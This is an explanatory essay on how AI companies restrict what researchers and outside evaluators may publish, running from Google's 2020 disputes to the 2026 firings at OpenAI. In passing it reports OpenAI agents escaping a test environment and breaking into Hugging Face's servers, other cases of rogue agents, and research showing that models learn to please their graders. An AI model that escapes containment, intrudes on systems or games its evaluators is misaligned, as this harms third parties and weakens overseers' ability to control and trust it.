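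Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google grant in November 2020 because he thought the company was building a leading ethics team. The following March, he turned down the $60,000 in solidarity with Gebru and Mitchell. His project was about how companies deploy AI that detects emotions, a subject very close to face and sentiment analysis. Google offered him the money without conditions, while its own staff had to consult lawyers and publicists before studying those topics. Stark said he could afford to refuse because his department was well funded.

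Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would accept no more money from the company. But a Google spokesperson told CNN that the company had made more than 6,500 grants over 15 years and that Stark was the first person to decline one. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field, remained open to Google's sponsorship. The protests embarrassed Google, which matters because it recruits professors, but they did not come close to cutting it off from academia.

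### Proposed remedies

According to VentureBeat, Gebru's former Ethical AI team wanted Google to clarify the sensitive topics review by the end of March 2021 and to publicly guarantee research integrity, even on subjects tied to its business such as large language models. Published rules would show outsiders the grounds on which a company may refuse a paper. To show how managers applied those grounds, the company would also have to publish how many papers it stopped or altered, and why.

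A notice on the paper itself would address the reader's problem more directly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors repeatedly about company ties, and to punish those who hide them. They also want editors to consider whether a company saw the results before deciding to go ahead with publication. Disclosure warns readers of a possible bias but doesn't show how large that bias is. Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough, and argue that people who study technology's effects on society should be financially independent of the companies that make it.

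Google employees went further in an open letter in March 2021, urging conferences to refuse to review any paper that company lawyers had edited. The rule would have given Google a strong reason to keep its lawyers away from research. It would also have kept conferences from reviewing the paper on memorised training data, whose main finding remained after the lawyers' edits, and punished authors who had fought such edits. Requiring a note that lawyers had edited the text would have done less harm to science.

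The same letter asked lawmakers for stronger whistleblower protection, as Gebru did. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, called the existing protection "totally insufficient" and worried that companies would hire the most talented researchers and then muzzle them. But whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct or a danger to the public. A lawyer who changes "concerns" to "considerations" has broken no law, so a statute would have to be very broad to protect an author who complains about the edit. It could more easily protect a researcher whose employer buries a finding that a product is doing serious harm.

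Gebru's other answer was to do the research outside the companies. In December 2021 she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute, having argued that an independent institute can do research that shows "fundamental flaws" in a company's technology. Such an institute could have done much of the work in dispute at Google, because the Stochastic Parrots paper drew on published studies and the memorisation paper attacked a model that anyone could download. An institute can't do the same with a system a company keeps closed, and Quartz noted that the cost of computing concentrates much of the major work in a few companies and universities.

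For closed systems, Bak-Coleman and colleagues welcome the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lays the groundwork for compulsory access to platform data. They also suggest that governments could make companies release internal research after a fixed time where there is evidence of suppression. They recognise that companies might respond by doing less research on harm. As a fallback, they suggest requiring companies to disclose which experiments they ran, even if the results stay private.

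## Control over publication at AI companies, 2022 to 2026

All three papers that Reuters described in 2020 came out in some form. Google's next public dispute was over a paper it refused to release at all, which examined whether one of the company's best-known scientific results was right.

### Google's chip-design research

In 2021 Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI system could design certain parts of a computer chip faster and better than people. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior researcher and manager at Google, doubted some of the claims and asked whether anyone had tested the system rigorously. According to *Google researchers fired after questioning AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, Google let him and a handful of researchers from inside and outside the company write a paper challenging the result. A "resolution committee" then rejected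 the paper for publication. Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022.

That month someone anonymously posted the draft online under the title *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. In it, Chatterjee and his co-authors reported that two methods built on basic software did better than Google's system. According to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*, one method won on a widely known benchmark, while the other won by a yardstick that belonged to Google itself.

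Google said it had refused to publish the draft because the draft did not meet the company's standards. It would not tell Reuters why it had dismissed Chatterjee but, according to PYMNTS, told The New York Times he was "terminated with cause". Goldie accused him of spreading misinformation about her and Mirhoseini for years. She said their paper had passed *Nature*'s peer review and chips built with the method were running in Google's data centres. Chatterjee's lawyer denied the accusation. She said in Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row* that his aim had been "transparency" about the science and that he had not leaked the draft.

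Mitchell's test would allow a company to reject a paper for poor quality. But in his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), Chatterjee alleged that Jeff Dean had founded and overseen the chip project. If so, Dean, the head of Google's research, had a stake in the result the draft attacked. Google could have avoided this problem by letting the authors submit to a journal, whose reviewers would presumably have rejected the paper if it was as weak as the company thought.

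The draft later received some outside support. Andrew Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng of the University of California, San Diego, spent about a year rebuilding Google's method from the part of the code that Google had released. Patrick Madden, a chip-design specialist at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that their results gave RePlAce, a conventional layout program, an advantage of 30 to 35 percent, in line with the leaked draft. Goldie and two co-authors rejected such criticism in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), whose subtitle calls it "unfounded skepticism." Readers need both papers to assess a disagreement this large among specialists, but the draft reached them only through a leak.

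### DeepMind's publication rules

In 2023 Google merged its Brain laboratory into DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. Two years later the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that DeepMind had made publication harder. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's edge in AI. The Financial Times also reported a six-month embargo on publishing certain finished papers.

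An embargo is fairly easy to defend. It protects ideas that competitors could copy, it can apply equally to flattering and unflattering results, and readers eventually get the paper. Google also had reason to regret its earlier openness. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* pointed out that Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but the company was late to profit from it.

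The same scientists said, however, that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. Competitors can't build anything from a Google model's poor test result, so unless those papers also explained how the models worked, protecting Google's reputation seems the likelier motive. DeepMind reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is harder to explain, since publishing would have embarrassed a rival, but perhaps managers feared that OpenAI would respond with similar research on Google's models.

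If the scientists are right, DeepMind was withholding whole results because of what they showed. In 2020, nobody had established that Google's review did this, and its known changes were to wording and examples. The evidence about DeepMind is still second-hand and does not include the number of papers affected.

Nicholas Carlini, whose paper on memorised training data Google's lawyers had edited, announced his resignation a month before the Financial Times report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) blamed DeepMind's leaders but praised the managers he dealt with every day. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined in 2018. He wanted research on security and flaws in machine learning to be open by default, and scientific papers to be free of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He had also complained about lawyers' wording in 2021,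 so the changes Google promised that year had not solved the problem, at least for him.

Carlini kept the details of his complaints private, so nobody can check them against particular papers. He did explain that he had seemed to publish without trouble because he had been willing to "just force my way through", whatever the rules were. Unlike a well-known researcher with other job offers, a new employee probably can't do that, so Carlini's steady publication record is poor evidence that his colleagues were free to publish.

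He then joined Anthropic for a year. As he understood its policy, the company kept its methods for training the best models private but published safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. "Never trust a company completely," he wrote. He reasoned that a company doesn't want anything, and that what matters is what its people want and what its procedures make easy or hard.

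### The lifetime ban on criticism

Unlike publication review, which applies to researchers only while they work for the company, a non-disparagement clause in a contract can forbid them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, had signed one. She resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military work, including Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with Israel, and an agreement letting the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she said that a senior manager had refused to let her raise Nimbus at a team meeting, and that the company had deleted news articles she posted in internal channels if they contained the word "genocide", under a rule against "aggressive language". After leaving, she criticised Google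 in public despite the clause.

Other British employees then checked their contracts and found similar terms. Dozens joined an internal discussion, some citing George Orwell's *1984*, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarised a Washington Post report of 3 November. A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the part covering former employees from its contracts for new hires, and told the Post that "we've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

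The employees also want Google to change the contracts they have already signed. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (Wilkins, 2026), one of them argues that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Whatever Google intended, the clause seems to me to have that effect. An executive's assurance is worth less than an amended contract, because a later executive could withdraw it. Liguori had been prepared for Google to fire her, but told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". British law protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, including after they leave, but only if they meet specific conditions.

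These reports don't include Google's reason for having the clause. Protecting trade secrets is very unlikely to be the reason, because an ordinary duty of confidentiality already does that. A ban on disparagement also protects the company from criticism based on public facts. Much of what Liguori objected to had been in the newspapers for years.

### OpenAI's economists and safety researchers

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gave data on the jobs AI might replace as an example of such research. An extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said this greater caution had contributed to the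 departure of at least two members of the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and later joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for threats to public safety, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope and that the team's "rigorous analysis" covered disruption as well as benefits. In an internal memo, an employee gave a different kind of reason. In the passages that Briefly reproduced from the Wired article, the employee did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but argued that because it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", it should take responsibility for outcomes and "build the solutions".

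This argument is not about secrecy or scientific quality. A forecast of job losses gives competitors nothing to copy. The memo's author may have hoped for more useful research that proposed remedies for the problems it identified. But economists who measure a harm usually can't supply the remedy themselves, and if they have to wait for one before publishing, the public learns about the harm late or never. In practice, the advice could have much the same effect as the Google manager's request for a "positive tone".

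The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI concerned contact with outsiders. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

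OpenAI said on 9 October that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

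The researchers had given their side a day earlier, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they never believed they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each case was different:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation went on.
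- Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. He says he checked in with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and had the knowledge of board members and senior executives.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

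Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak's case fits that explanation better than Wang's, since opening an executive's email has no obvious connection with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't determine why they were fired, because OpenAI hasn't published the rules it says the three broke or how it says they broke them. Breaching confidentiality is a legitimate reason to dismiss someone, and the details may themselves be confidential. Still, the effect on colleagues depends on what they can learn from the case. Korbak and colleagues write that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" is now a reason for dismissal, everyone is left guessing where the line is.

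The dismissals came when AI researchers were unusually outspoken. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described "largely freewheeling policies" that let leading researchers criticise rivals and discuss the AI race online. Companies listen to these researchers because they are so scarce. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly attacked. At Anthropic, several employees publicly endorsed the concerns of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned over the company's safety practices. This freedom of speech is real, but it covers opinions more than evidence, since a researcher may be able to call a company reckless online but still need its permission to publish the supporting data.

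Companies have also published findings that reflect badly on them. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, as Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, found that a common training method can teach models to please whoever grades them. These disclosures show that OpenAI did not suppress every unflattering result, but not what share it published. Some of the incidents would also have been hard to hide because they involved another company's servers.

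### What outside evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised more independent scrutiny by embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

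In private negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

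Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say so when the cuts were large.

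Later terms were looser for the most trusted evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. One fear in the fired researchers' letter was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR is among the four groups.

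The company sees the text before publication and can remove material, as Google could in its 2020 review. Anthropic's right to approve reports from new firms goes further and closely resembles Google's ordinary PubApprove process. But the stated power over METR at Anthropic and the four groups at OpenAI is much narrower than the one Google's lawyers used. A company that can only redact confidential details can delete a sentence, but it can't change "concerns" to "considerations". Google couldn't have used such a power to remove YouTube from the recommender paper or the copyright finding from the memorisation paper, because neither was secret. If the evaluator marks a cut, readers can also see that a passage is missing, whereas Google's edits left no trace in the published papers.

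The definition of confidential information matters because, as one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. A new training method, for example, might be both a valuable secret and the reason a model has become hard to monitor. A company lawyer and an evaluator, both acting honestly, would disagree about whether to publish a description of that method. Delay is also a problem for warnings about a model, which lose much of their value if the company releases the model first. A six-month wait for a paper on a clever technique does the public little harm.

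Outside evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. OpenAI can't dismiss METR's staff as it dismissed Korbak, but a company can decline to renew an evaluator's access or contract. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better.

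Employees in California have some legal protection that Google's researchers lacked in 2020. SB 53, a state law on the most advanced AI models, has been in force since January 2026 and requires whistleblower protections (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). It protects staff who assess or manage the most serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The law does not protect publishing a paper or briefing a journalist, so a researcher could lawfully warn the attorney general about a dangerous model and still need the company's approval to publish the evidence.
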